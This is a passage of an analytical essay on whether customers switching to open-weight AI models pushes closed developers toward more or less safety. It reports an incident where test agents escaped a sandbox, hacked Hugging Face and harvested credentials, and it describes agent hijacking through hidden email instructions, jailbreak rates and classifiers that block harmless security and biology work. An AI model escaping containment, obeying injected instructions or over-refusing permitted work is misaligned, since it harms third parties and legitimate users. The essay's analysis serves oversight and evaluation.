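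If half of the 0.3 gap consists of protections against a malicious operator, which an honest firm doesn't need, the loss from the departures falls from 0.06 to 0.03. Their deterrent effect then makes them worthwhile if they prevent at least about 18% of breaches.

Powerful models could be dangerous even if their operator doesn't misuse them. Amodei also mentioned that they may have serious alignment problems, meaning they may act in ways their developers and users didn't intend. This could happen as easily at an honest firm as at any other.

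An honest firm can also harm people through carelessness. Suppose the support firm lets its model read incoming email and look up customer records. Someone sends an email with hidden instructions to forward the records, and the model follows them. Security researchers call this agent hijacking. In this case it harms the firm's customers, who had no say in which model the firm used.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2's resistance to attacks in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). CAISI ran the downloaded weights on its own servers, much as a self-hosting firm would, and put the model in a simulated office with attacks planted in the email, calendar and documents. None of the publicly available attacks it tried succeeded against GLM-5.2. CAISI then used an automated system to search for attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more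 of these attempts than the other open-weight models, but fewer than the closed American ones.

The tailored attacks covered only one malicious task and one way of delivering it, so the comparison is narrow. It does suggest that a firm moving from a closed American model to GLM-5.2 would expose its customers to some extra risk. How much depends on what the firm lets the model do. A firm that knows its new model is easier to hijack can restrict the model's access, for example by keeping it from opening customer records so that it can't forward them.

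### What the open-weight developer gains

A customer that downloads free weights and runs them itself pays the model's developer nothing. Switching could still reward that developer in other ways, which would be a problem if the customer thinks the developer is no more careful than the one it left.

GLM's developer, Z.ai, is a good case to check because it is listed in Hong Kong and has to publish accounts. CAISI puts Z.ai's 2025 revenue at $105 million and its market value on 17 July 2026 at $65 billion, up from $7 billion when it listed in January. Investors were valuing the company at about 620 times its 2025 revenue, so they were paying for something other than current sales.

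Not all self-hosting is free, however. Z.ai earned money from customers who ran its models themselves if they bought an installation instead of only downloading the weights. *China's Zhipu posts 132% rise in annual revenue on AI boom* (Mo and Chen, 2026) reports that selling models for installation on clients' own servers was Z.ai's core business in 2025. *Chinese AI star Zhipu sees wider loss on R&D spending* (CnTechPost, 2026) puts these sales at 73.7% of revenue.

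Its business then shifted quickly toward hosted services. According to Z.ai's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026), its hosted platform and API brought in 825 million yuan ($123 million) in the first half of 2026, about 28 times as much as a year earlier. They made up 86.5% of revenue, while the share from installations on clients' servers fell to 13.5%. A customer who leaves a closed developer for Z.ai's hosted service therefore rewards Z.ai by paying it.

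Independent hosts may also start sharing revenue with the developers of open-weight models. Ekonomim's *Çinli yapay zekâ şirketi Z.ai'nin geliri yüzde 400 arttı* reports that Z.ai is considering revenue-sharing deals with cloud companies around the world. It also puts Z.ai's annual recurring revenue at $1.6 billion by the end of August.

Investors have given Z.ai far more money than customers have. Its market value passed HK$1 trillion on 22 June, within a week of GLM-5.2's release (Feng, 2026, *Zhipu AI market cap tops HK$1 trillion after GLM-5.2 release*). A company can turn some of its market value into cash by selling new shares. Z.ai did this in July at HK$1,588 a share and raised about HK$31.4 billion (李, 2026, *云端商业化提速，智谱上半年营收同比增近400%，开放平台及API收入暴增2736%*). That is about $4 billion, or 38 times its 2025 revenue. In September, it raised roughly another $5 billion from shares and convertible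 bonds, mainly for computing power and its next generation of models (AktienCheck, 2026, *Z.AI Aktie*).

It is much less clear that adoption earned Z.ai this money. Li (2026), in *Z.ai's HK$1tn rally tests China AI boom*, asked whether investors were pricing a real shift in technology or speculating on a stock with few shares available to trade. By October the shares had fallen 81% from their June high, although Mint reports that Chinese models continued to dominate use worldwide. That fall is a reason for caution about crediting adoption. On 1 December AktienCheck put the company's market value at about HK$185 billion ($24 billion). At that value, selling the same number of shares as in July would have raised less than a quarter as much.

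Z.ai may also have to repay money it raised in September. Its monthly report to the stock exchange, *股份发行人证券变动的月报表2026年11月* (2026), lists 20.14 billion yuan of bonds due in 2027 that holders can exchange for shares at HK$892.50 each. With the shares at HK$379, holders would be better off taking repayment in cash.

The influence a developer gains when firms adopt its open-weight model is harder to measure. The release of Kimi K3 helped set off a national argument over whether to restrict open weights, and Chinese models have pushed American developers to cut prices. Wide use of the models probably contributed to both, but one firm's download adds almost nothing to that use.

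One objection is that adopters help pay for the next release. Today's weights are public whatever the support firm does, but next year's will exist only if someone pays to train them. In the first half of 2026, Z.ai spent 2.13 billion yuan on research and development. Its gross profit (revenue minus the direct cost of providing the service) was 252 million yuan. Even if all of that profit went into research, customers would have covered only about an eighth of the cost.

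A customer who pays Z.ai therefore contributes a little to the next model directly, and probably more by adding to the growth that Z.ai can show investors. A firm that downloads the weights for free or uses an independent host with no revenue-sharing deal contributes much less. A customer who wants to punish a closed developer without doing much to finance the next open-weight release can do either.

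Even when a customer pays Z.ai, the closed developer will often lose more revenue than Z.ai gains, because customers move partly for a lower price. The Standard's *China's Zhipu AI revenue quintuples in first half, loss narrows* (2026) describes the revenues of Z.ai and its Chinese rival MiniMax as a fraction of American labs' revenues, even as their open models gain users around the world. Anthropic's annualized revenue was above $65 billion by the end of July, about 40 times Z.ai's a month later.

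### Customers too small to notice

Anthropic may not notice when the support firm leaves, because the firm's $100,000 a year is about 1/670,000 of Anthropic's revenue.

Rapid growth also hides much larger losses. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew 45% in three months, which works out to an increase of roughly $5.2 billion. If customers who supplied 1% of revenue had left, growth at that pace would have replaced the lost revenue in about three days. There was also little sign of customers leaving in the summer. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* reported in July that businesses kept paying Anthropic premium prices despite a backlash over cost and restrictions.

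Managers who do notice a loss still have to work out the cause. Mowshowitz thought 45% was a poor quarter for Anthropic and suggested several explanations, including disappointing models, a strong competitor, problems with data retention and seasonal demand. If customers had also left over a skipped safety test, that would have been one more possible explanation.

A small customer who leaves quietly therefore deters almost nothing. Explaining why helps, because the developer can then count the departures its conduct caused. A firm can combine the two responses Hirschman distinguished, exit and voice, by cancelling its account and giving its reasons in the same email. A small customer can also put pressure on larger buyers. A software company that resells model access to thousands of small firms can move all of their requests by changing one default setting, and a developer is much more likely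 to notice that.

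## The case that open-weight competition punishes caution

Open-weight models tend to refuse fewer requests than closed ones, so a developer that loses customers to GLM and doesn't hear why may well conclude that it has too many safeguards.

The third view is that open-weight competition usually punishes caution. A strict filter annoys paying customers, an open-weight model gives them somewhere to go, and the developer loosens the filter to keep them. On this view, customers' ability to leave does influence developers, but toward less safety.

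The worked example from earlier can show when this would happen. Suppose the closed model's safeguards block some legitimate work, and cutting safety from 0.9 to 0.7 would give each customer back work worth *k*. The breach then lowers the open model's advantage *D* from 30 to 30 − *k*, and the customers who prefer the open model are those with *t* below

(30 − *k*)/0.3.

If *k* is 0, the cutoff is 100 and the developer loses 29% of its customers, as before. If *k* is 12, the cutoff stays at 60 and nobody leaves. Above 12, breaking the promise makes the closed model more attractive. At 15, for example, 75% of customers choosing afresh would pick it, compared with 70% while the developer kept the promise.

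This argument applies only to safeguards that customers run into. If its supplier skips a dangerous-capability test, the support firm might get a new model a few weeks sooner, but it gains nothing else.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents from an OpenAI test broke into Hugging Face, which runs a repository of AI models. OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software vulnerabilities. To measure their full ability, it had switched off the classifiers it uses in its products. It relied on a sandbox (an isolated computing environment) to contain the models.

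OpenAI later reported that the agents got out on 8 July through a previously unknown flaw in a service that supplied them with software packages. They guessed that Hugging Face might host solutions to their test tasks and went looking for them. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and some came from GPT-5.6 Sol.

According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the agents broke in by uploading a malicious dataset that exploited two weaknesses in how the company processes datasets, which let them run code on its machines. They collected passwords and access keys, then moved into several internal clusters over a weekend. By OpenAI's count, they ran code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's AI-based monitoring detected the intrusion, and the company found no tampering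 with the public models or datasets.

Hugging Face then had to work out what the intruders had done from a log of more than 17,000 recorded actions. It first sent the log to leading closed models through their APIs. The requests contained real attack commands and exploit code, and the providers' guardrails blocked them because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. So the company ran GLM-5.2 on its own infrastructure and used it to reconstruct the timeline, trace which credentials the agents had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. It estimates that this took hours instead of the usual days.

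A closed developer's carelessness caused the emergency, and the open model was the one that would help because closed developers' caution kept their models from doing so. OpenAI had warning signs beforehand. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged odd traffic. Staff traced it to agents passing each other messages through the package service, but advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of the service. OpenAI took it offline, repaired it, and resumed cyber testing on 7 July, a day before the agents reached the internet. The failure was in OpenAI's own conduct and didn't affect its customers, who were using models with the production safeguards on.

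The case is weaker evidence of customers leaving than it looks. Hugging Face chose GLM-5.2 before it knew whose agents had attacked it, so it wasn't punishing OpenAI. It didn't name the providers whose models refused, so it's unclear whether OpenAI was among them. It reported moving one task and didn't mention cancelling any account. It also wanted to self-host because the logs contained working credentials that it didn't want to send to anyone, and better filtering wouldn't change that. It advised other defenders to have a capable model vetted and ready to run before an incident, and added that the episode was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

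### How Fable 5's classifiers catch harmless requests

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It offers the same underlying model, with fewer safeguards, to selected organisations as Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic considers the model dangerous in the wrong hands because it is so good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, so Fable has classifiers that watch for such requests. SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public* describes a first stage that checks the model's internal activity for signs of misuse and a second classifier that makes the final decision on anything flagged. When the classifiers block a request, a less capable Claude model answers it and Anthropic tells the user.

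Anthropic sorts security work into four categories. It prohibits some work outright, such as writing ransomware. It also blocks "high-risk dual use" work, such as penetration testing, in which professionals attack a system with its owner's permission. It allows much "low-risk dual use" work, such as scanning public systems, but still blocks a large fraction. It doesn't intend to block benign work, such as log analysis and incident response.

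By that scheme, Hugging Face's investigation was benign. But the logs were full of things that belong in the prohibited category, and a classifier sees the text, not the purpose. (Hugging Face didn't say whether Fable 5 was one of the models it tried.)

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately sets its classifiers to block requests that are probably harmless but have a small chance of being harmful. The company calls this zone the safety margin and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch, so a request has to look very clearly safe to get through.

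A wider safety margin blocks many more harmless requests than harmful ones, because most requests near the line are harmless. In an invented example, 1,000 of a million security-related requests are harmful. A narrow filter stops 900 of the harmful requests and 1% of the rest, or 9,990 harmless ones. A wider filter stops 990 harmful requests and 10% of the rest, or 99,900. For each additional harmful request it stops, the wider filter blocks about 1,000 more harmless ones. That could be a good trade if the harmful request would have shut down a hospital, but the 1,000 other users see only that the model refused a harmless request.

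The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks, because a prompt that gets slightly past the filter usually unlocks something in the margin rather than something dangerous. SC Media reports that in Anthropic's automated tests, which mostly used simple tasks, 5.4% of attacks succeeded against Fable 5, compared with 56.6% against Claude Opus 4.8.

At launch, Anthropic reported that the classifiers triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. In SecurityWeek's *Industry Reactions to Claude Fable 5*, Varin Khera of the security company SECStrike.ai mistook this for a false-positive rate. The figure includes correct blocks as well as mistaken ones, and it covers all users' sessions, including those of people drafting emails. If security work made up 4% of sessions and the classifiers interrupted every one of those, the average could still be below 5%.

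People who do security work reported much more trouble than the average suggests. Khera's company found that routine defensive prompts, including those that mentioned CVEs (the standard labels for publicly known vulnerabilities), often triggered the classifiers. Valentina Palmiotti, who leads offensive research at IBM's X-Force, wrote that Fable 5 rejected anything even loosely connected to security, including reading a blog post. The security researcher Matt Suiche said that asking it to "write secure code" was enough to trigger the classifiers. Independent testers ran into the same problem, and *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* shows a fallback rate of 100% on the ProgramBench benchmark.

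These anecdotes come from the users most likely to hit the filter, some of whom sell security services, but they fit Anthropic's own description of what it built. They don't show that annoyed customers choose open-weight models. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs told SecurityWeek that he does his offensive security work on Claude Opus 4.6, an older model without the cyber classifier. He is still a paying Anthropic customer, though he pays less.

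### What Sacks and Ng conclude

David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI and crypto czar, used the Hugging Face case to argue against such filters in general. *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) quotes his post saying there is "no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without issue". He thinks the limits only make American companies less competitive. He also cited a developer who said that Kimi K3 had fixed 15 critical security bugs after OpenAI's and Anthropic's models refused. *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) notes that this is one user's account rather than a benchmark result.

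Andrew Ng, who founded the education company DeepLearning.AI, endorsed Sacks's point in *When Guardrails Go Wrong* (Ng, 2026). He argues that, as with a hammer, a manufacturer can do only so much to make a language model safe, and whether it helps or harms depends mostly on who uses it. He would therefore put more effort into responsible use than into making models safe. He accepts that models should refuse some requests, such as detailed directions for hurting people, so his disagreement with Anthropic is about which requests they should refuse. He also thinks that much AI safety work now exists to frighten governments into regulating open competitors.

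Part of Sacks's argument is sound. If an attacker can get the same help from a model anyone can download, a closed developer's refusal stops only its own customers. Anthropic partly agrees. In June, after researchers at Amazon got Fable 5 to identify vulnerabilities despite its safeguards, Anthropic tested other models and found that several weaker ones, including Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. It concluded that the researchers had unlocked only routine defensive work.

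But when Sacks writes that Chinese models handle a task "without issue", he knows only that they didn't refuse it, not what their users did next. His argument also covers only tasks that open models do as well as a closed developer's model. The developer can't cleanly separate these from the tasks its own model does better, so a filter that reliably stops those will also stop some that open models do equally well.

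### Letting verified customers through

A closed developer can keep security customers without loosening the filter for everyone by running a verified-access programme, in which it checks a customer and then lifts some of the safeguards for that customer alone. In the worked example, the customer gets *k* back and safety stays at 0.9 for everybody else. Anthropic says it will block penetration testing and similar work on Fable 5 until it can better limit access to people it knows to be legitimate.

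About 200 organisations already had the earlier Mythos model through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for companies that defend important software. When Fable 5 launched, Anthropic offered them Mythos 5 with the cyber safeguards lifted. It has since set up a Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives biologists and others in the field more permissive safeguards. OpenAI also appears to be relaxing restrictions on GPT-5.6-cyber for trusted researchers, according to a headline carried in Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*.

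This is the best answer to the third view, though it reaches few customers so far. A company under attack over a weekend has no time to apply for verification. It could get verified in advance, just as Hugging Face advises preparing a model in advance, but verification wouldn't have kept Hugging Face's credentials in-house. Anthropic also stores all traffic on its Mythos-class models for 30 days, which is a drawback for a firm whose logs contain working passwords. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Forlini that open models let his team work "without asking anyone's permission". His business depends on open models, but a defender with no such interest could want the same thing.

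### Attackers and defenders with the same tools

Delangue and Ng also claim more broadly that open models make everyone safer because they help defenders. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports Delangue's view that a system that stops one attack can go on to stop millions. Henry Papadatos of the safety nonprofit SaferAI calls this overstated, because attackers move faster than defenders. A ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, which is too fast for a hospital to keep up.

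Figures that security companies gave SecurityWeek support him. Devin Maguire of Cycode cited a Verizon report that puts the median time to patch a vulnerability at 43 days. Gidi Cohen of Bonfy.AI noted that Mythos Preview had built working exploits from a published vulnerability in less than a day. If attackers and defenders get the same model at the same time, an attacker can use it the same day, while a defender may still be scheduling the repair a month later. Hugging Face could set up a model with about 753 billion parameters on its own infrastructure during an emergency, but few hospitals could do the same.

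Papadatos argues against publishing dangerous capabilities in the first place. He can be right about that and Sacks can still be right about the closed models' refusal to read Hugging Face's logs, because GLM-5.2 was already public by then and the refusal protected nobody from it.

### Rules that depend on what rivals do

Competition could also loosen safeguards without a single customer leaving, because developers have written their rivals' behaviour into their own safety frameworks.

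In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company commits to safeguards for models that reach either of two danger levels, High or Critical, in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, or AI self-improvement. A section on "marginal risk" covers what happens if another developer releases a model at one of these levels without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can rigorously confirm this, it may lower its own requirements in that area, on three conditions:

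- It judges that doing so doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to support that claim.

The clause drew criticism as soon as OpenAI published it, as Fortune (2025) reported.

The section doesn't mention open weights, but it doesn't exclude them either, so an open-weight model that reached the High level would appear to count. OpenAI might even find the conditions easier to meet than it would with a closed rival's model. The third condition becomes very weak when users can remove the other model's safeguards, because almost any filter is more protective than none. Nearly all the restraint then comes from the first condition. OpenAI could meet that condition for tasks the open model already does well, since anyone can get that help elsewhere.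 Meeting it would be much harder if OpenAI's own model were more capable. For example, an open model at High would do little to justify weaker safeguards on a closed model at Critical.

The wording may change. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework because its models were reaching thresholds that had previously been hypothetical.

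Anthropic's rule works in the opposite direction. The current version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, separates what the company plans to do regardless of others from a stricter set of recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic commits to following the stricter set only where it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. Its earlier policy, which it abandoned in February 2026, committed it to keep the risk from its own models acceptably low whatever other developers did. Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that this included a commitment to pause development.

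Anthropic's reason is that if careful developers pause while others carry on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". According to PC Gamer, Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The policy's introduction refers to AI developers in general, not specifically to those that publish weights. A single open-weight developer that ignored the recommendations could therefore release Anthropic from them, if Anthropic counted that developer as relevant. Anthropic promises to keep its existing protections against biological and chemical weapons whatever other developers do.

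The rule for Fable 5's cyber classifiers also depends on what rival models can do, so its effect can change without a formal decision. Anthropic tries to block Fable 5 from finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't find, and would rather allow the rest. As open-weight models improve, there are fewer vulnerabilities to block. Anthropic grades jailbreaks in a similar way. A jailbreak that helped a model find the Log4Shell flaw would have been serious in December 2021, when nothing else could find it, but would not matter now that every scanner can.

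Each move of the line may add almost no risk, but under such a rule, the least careful of the capable developers decides where the line is for everyone.

### Has a developer loosened a safeguard to keep customers?

The clearest retreat from caution so far is Anthropic's decision to give up its unconditional commitments. Anthropic cited competition in general as the reason, without mentioning lost customers or singling out open-weight developers. It also wrote that the situation it feared, in which others race ahead while a careful developer pauses, had not yet arisen.

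Changes to filters are harder to classify, because a developer will announce fewer false positives whether it has loosened a filter or corrected it. Loosening the filter also lets more harmful requests through, but correcting it does not, because a corrected filter is better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a change that looks mostly like a correction. At launch, the company had blocked almost every biology question and said it would narrow the filter as soon as it could. Over the following weeks, it consulted experts, rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained the classifier. In testing, biology requests diverted to a weaker model fell by about 85%. Questions about lab results and symptoms now mostly get through, while virology, toxicology and molecular design remain blocked. Anthropic says it verified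 that the new classifier still "generally" triggers on harmful and dual-use research, but it gives no before-and-after figure, so outsiders can't rule out some loosening. Anthropic acknowledges in the paper that users were frustrated but doesn't mention any who left.

Claude Opus 5, a later model, diverts security requests less often than Fable 5. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* presents this as an answer to complaints about Fable 5. It also says that Anthropic kept cybersecurity tasks out of Opus 5's training. A less dangerous model needs less filtering, so diverting fewer requests doesn't show that Anthropic accepted more risk.

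Complaints did change one safeguard quickly. Fable 5 launched with a filter that silently gave users a weaker model when they asked for help with some advanced AI development. Researchers, including Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast.ai, objected, and Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic gave way the day after launch. It apologised for hiding the filter, in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces, and made the switch visible, but it kept the filter. In Hirschman's terms, the critics used voice rather than exit, since hardly anyone had had time to leave.

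So none of these cases shows a developer weakening a safeguard because customers left. This is only modest evidence against the third view, because a company that weakened one for that reason would have a strong incentive to call the change a correction. The commercial pressure may also have been light, since businesses were still paying Anthropic's premium prices in July.

Other pressures pushed developers toward caution. The US government's intervention over the Amazon researchers' findings took Fable 5 off the market for more than two weeks in June and led Anthropic to add a stricter classifier. The classifier blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but Anthropic admits that it also interrupts ordinary coding and debugging more often. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI added monitoring throughout development, paused some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned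 training run on hold. OpenAI took these steps while GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 were close behind the best closed models.

Most of OpenAI's new precautions apply inside the company, but they still affect when customers get new models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) acknowledges that the new requirements slow the company's releases and that it has held back GPT-6.1 Astra. If an open-weight developer releases a better model first, a customer who needs one may leave because of this caution, even if OpenAI has never refused their requests.

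## How much less safe the open-weight alternatives are

All three views assume that the open-weight model is less safe. The worked example represented safety as 0.4 for the open model and 0.7 for the closed one after the breach. Real evaluations don't produce a single number like this for each model, because a model can refuse to help a hacker and still obey instructions hidden in an email, and a company with a careless laboratory can still sell a well-guarded product.

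### Misuse safeguards

CAISI's July 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2 is especially useful to a firm thinking of leaving a closed developer, because CAISI tested each model's safeguards roughly as a customer would find them. The closed American models ran with their developers' classifiers on, while GLM-5.2 had only the refusals that Z.ai had trained into it, as it would if a firm downloaded it and added no filters. Z.ai's own service might do better, but CAISI didn't test it.

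CAISI sent each model 30 requests for help with cyberattacks, all with an openly malicious or unauthorised purpose. GLM-5.2 refused most of them. CAISI then tried 30 publicly available jailbreaks and scored each model on the one that worked best against it, and GLM-5.2 still refused most requests. The jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed, so an attacker using them would tend to get worse help.

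The result was very different when nobody mentioned a crime. CAISI gave the models ten tasks from ExploitBench, a benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. In each task, the model gets a version of Chrome's JavaScript engine with a known flaw and has to build the most powerful exploit it can. GLM-5.2 never refused, even though a task could run to 300 turns. Ten tasks is a small sample, though. A model that refused a quarter of such tasks would still accept all ten about 6% of the time.

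According to The Next Web, GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's offensive-cyber or dual-use biology tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the cyber benchmark on it. This seems to conflict with CAISI's finding that GLM-5.2 refused most malicious requests, but SaferAI's tasks were probably more like the exploit benchmark than the 30 openly criminal requests. If so, GLM-5.2 mainly refuses requests that state a bad intention, which an attacker can easily leave out.

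Models are sometimes right to answer requests that safety tests expect them to refuse. Penetration testers want the same help that CAISI's exploit test counts against GLM-5.2, and Hugging Face's investigators needed something close to it.

GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models, but less often than the other Chinese models. CAISI graded only whether a model answered and how much detail it gave, not accuracy, so a detailed wrong answer counts against a model as heavily as a detailed correct one.

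Such a test also doesn't measure how often a model refuses harmless questions. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio tries to measure both kinds of refusal with 542 biology prompts, some hazardous and some harmless. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) shows one Anthropic model answering about 37% of the harmless prompts in October and about 57% in early November, while most models barely changed. A model that refuses so many harmless questions will look good on a test that counts only refusals. The jump also shows that a closed model can change while customers are using it, for better or worse, whereas a firm with downloaded weights keeps the version it tested.

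Kimi K3's safeguards did no better than GLM-5.2's on exploits. CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), tested the model in July 2026. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the safeguards didn't stop it from attempting exploit development or offensive cyber operations.

Anyone who self-hosts an open-weight model can remove its safeguards. CAISI therefore treats its results, which it got through prompting alone, as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse GLM-5.2.

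Some closed models have very weak safeguards too. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, from the nonprofit Far.ai, estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Far.ai failed to break Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but broke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each. Investigators at the US Government Accountability Office got viable attack plans from older versions of Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini in under 12 hours each, although all four refused at first. Homeland Security Newswire's *A Weak First Lock* notes that these were the consumer versions available in spring 2026, so they predate Fable 5 and its classifiers.

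The newest comparison is Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (2026), a public tracker of safety tests that the security company launched on 1 December. Gray Swan pays for these tests itself and has a published conflict-of-interest policy, but it also does private evaluations for AI laboratories. The tracker puts the chance that a single jailbreak attempt gets help with chemical weapons at 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon, both closed models. For biological weapons, the figures are 2.9% and 6.2%.

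Gray Swan also ran a public contest in November, in which 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts to break AI models. They succeeded in 0.3% of attempts against GPT-6.1 Terra, the hardest target, and 11.4% of attempts against the easiest, Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

Much of the closed models' advantage may come from the filters around them. Before OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, SecureBio tested an early version with the system-level classifiers switched off. That version rarely refused requests on a benchmark about evading biological screening, while every version with the full production safeguards refused the whole task (SecureBio, *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, 2026). After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every request even without the classifiers.

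On this task, an early version of OpenAI's flagship model was permissive once testers removed its filters. CAISI tests open-weight models without such filters by default. An honest firm using an open-weight model can replace some of those filters, but criminals won't, and nobody can force them to.

When people host an open-weight model themselves, its developer can't see their requests or catch misuse by monitoring their accounts. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes how Anthropic discovered people using Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, then banned and reported accounts. Anthropic could do this partly because it could see the requests.

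The risk from weaker misuse safeguards therefore falls on the potential victims of attacks, most of whom aren't customers of either developer. The support firm bears very little of that risk and adds little to it by switching models.

### How far behind the open models are

The harm a criminal can do with an unguarded model depends on how capable the model is. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro have cyber capabilities similar to those of the best closed models from four to seven months earlier. In tests of open models from January to September 2025, the lag was six to ten months.

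The four-month figure comes from 70 short tasks that each test a particular skill, such as finding a vulnerability or working out what a compiled program does. On these tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6 from February. The seven-month figure comes from simulated networks in which a model must plan and carry out a long attack on its own. There, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5 from November 2025.

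DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse on the main simulated network than the headline range implies. It scored below Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out seven months earlier and wasn't among the best closed models for cyber work even then. UK AISI treats its network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than short tasks, and because a model that stalls may lack hacking skill or the ability to keep track of a long job.

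CAISI's figures for GLM-5.2 are close to UK AISI's. CAISI also found that the model's cyber capabilities are similar to Opus 4.6's and that its overall capabilities are level with GPT-5.2's from December 2025, a lag of about six months.

Public benchmarks can make the capability gap between open-weight and closed models look smaller than it is. On SWE-bench Verified, a public set of real programming problems, GLM-5.2 scored 75% in CAISI's tests and Opus 4.8 scored 87%. On a private CAISI test of rewriting programs in other languages, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Opus 4.8 scored 61%. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 roughly between Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than Opus 4.6 on the private test. Public benchmark problems may end up in a model's training data, while nobody outside CAISI has seen the private ones.

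UK AISI's estimate has several other limits:

- It covers only cyber capabilities, so it gives no lag for biology or for ordinary office work.
- UK AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models, so it probably underestimates them slightly.
- The simulated networks had no human defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, which makes them easier to attack than a well-run company.
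- The dates are release dates, and developers have models that they haven't released.

A lag in months is also a poor measure of potential harm. The closed models that GLM-5.2 matched came out before April 2026, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 produced some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that UK AISI had seen. UK AISI warns that its estimate doesn't predict whether future open models will repeat those jumps.

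Kimi K3, released in July, scored 32% on ExploitBench in the joint test, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. K3 didn't achieve the most serious result, running arbitrary code on the target, in any of the 41 tasks. The most capable closed models achieved it in 20 on average. On a simulated company network with a 32-step attack path, K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the most capable American models reached step 28.5.

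In one of its ten attempts, though, K3 completed the whole attack. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that it can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone directs it to and gives it initial access. A model well behind the frontier can therefore still do a great deal of damage to a small business.

Open models are also cheaper to run. UK AISI estimates that a long run on one of its simulated networks costs about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. For the price of one Opus run, an attacker could run DeepSeek's model about 70 times. The extra runs won't help much if the model gets stuck at the same step every time, but they help more when the attacker can try many poorly defended targets.

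The lag does give defenders time to prepare. If a closed model finds a vulnerability four months before open models can, a company that patches at the 43-day median has time to fix it. But half of patches take longer than that, and the lag helps only if someone uses the closed model to look for the flaw.

In August, Z.ai delayed publishing the weights of its next model, GLM-5.3, for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, responded within days by warning about open-weight models with cyber skills near the state of the art. OpenAI competes with those models, but Z.ai's own delay supports his warning.

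### Security of the customer's own deployment

The support firm has more to lose from agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document that the firm's model reads.

GLM-5.2's perfect record against public attacks comes from a test with 31 attacks, four malicious tasks and three places to hide an attack (emails, calendar entries and documents). For each combination, CAISI chose the attack that had worked best in a separate trial, as a real attacker would. GLM-5.2 was less resistant to tailored attacks than the closed American models were.

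GLM still did much better than the open-weight models CAISI had evaluated the year before. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* cites its 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek, which found that attackers could trick DeepSeek's models more easily than leading American models into sending phishing emails, running malware and handing over login credentials. The comparison shows that a model can have open weights without being that easy to hijack, but not that DeepSeek improved, because GLM comes from a different company.

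Public attacks are a weak test, because developers can train their models to resist them. The competition that CAISI analysed used human attackers, who adapt their methods. More than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models, and they hijacked every model at least once.

Attacks that worked on the more robust models often worked on the less robust ones too, but the reverse was rare. A firm that moves to a less robust model is therefore exposed to attacks developed against its old supplier's model as well as those aimed at its new one.

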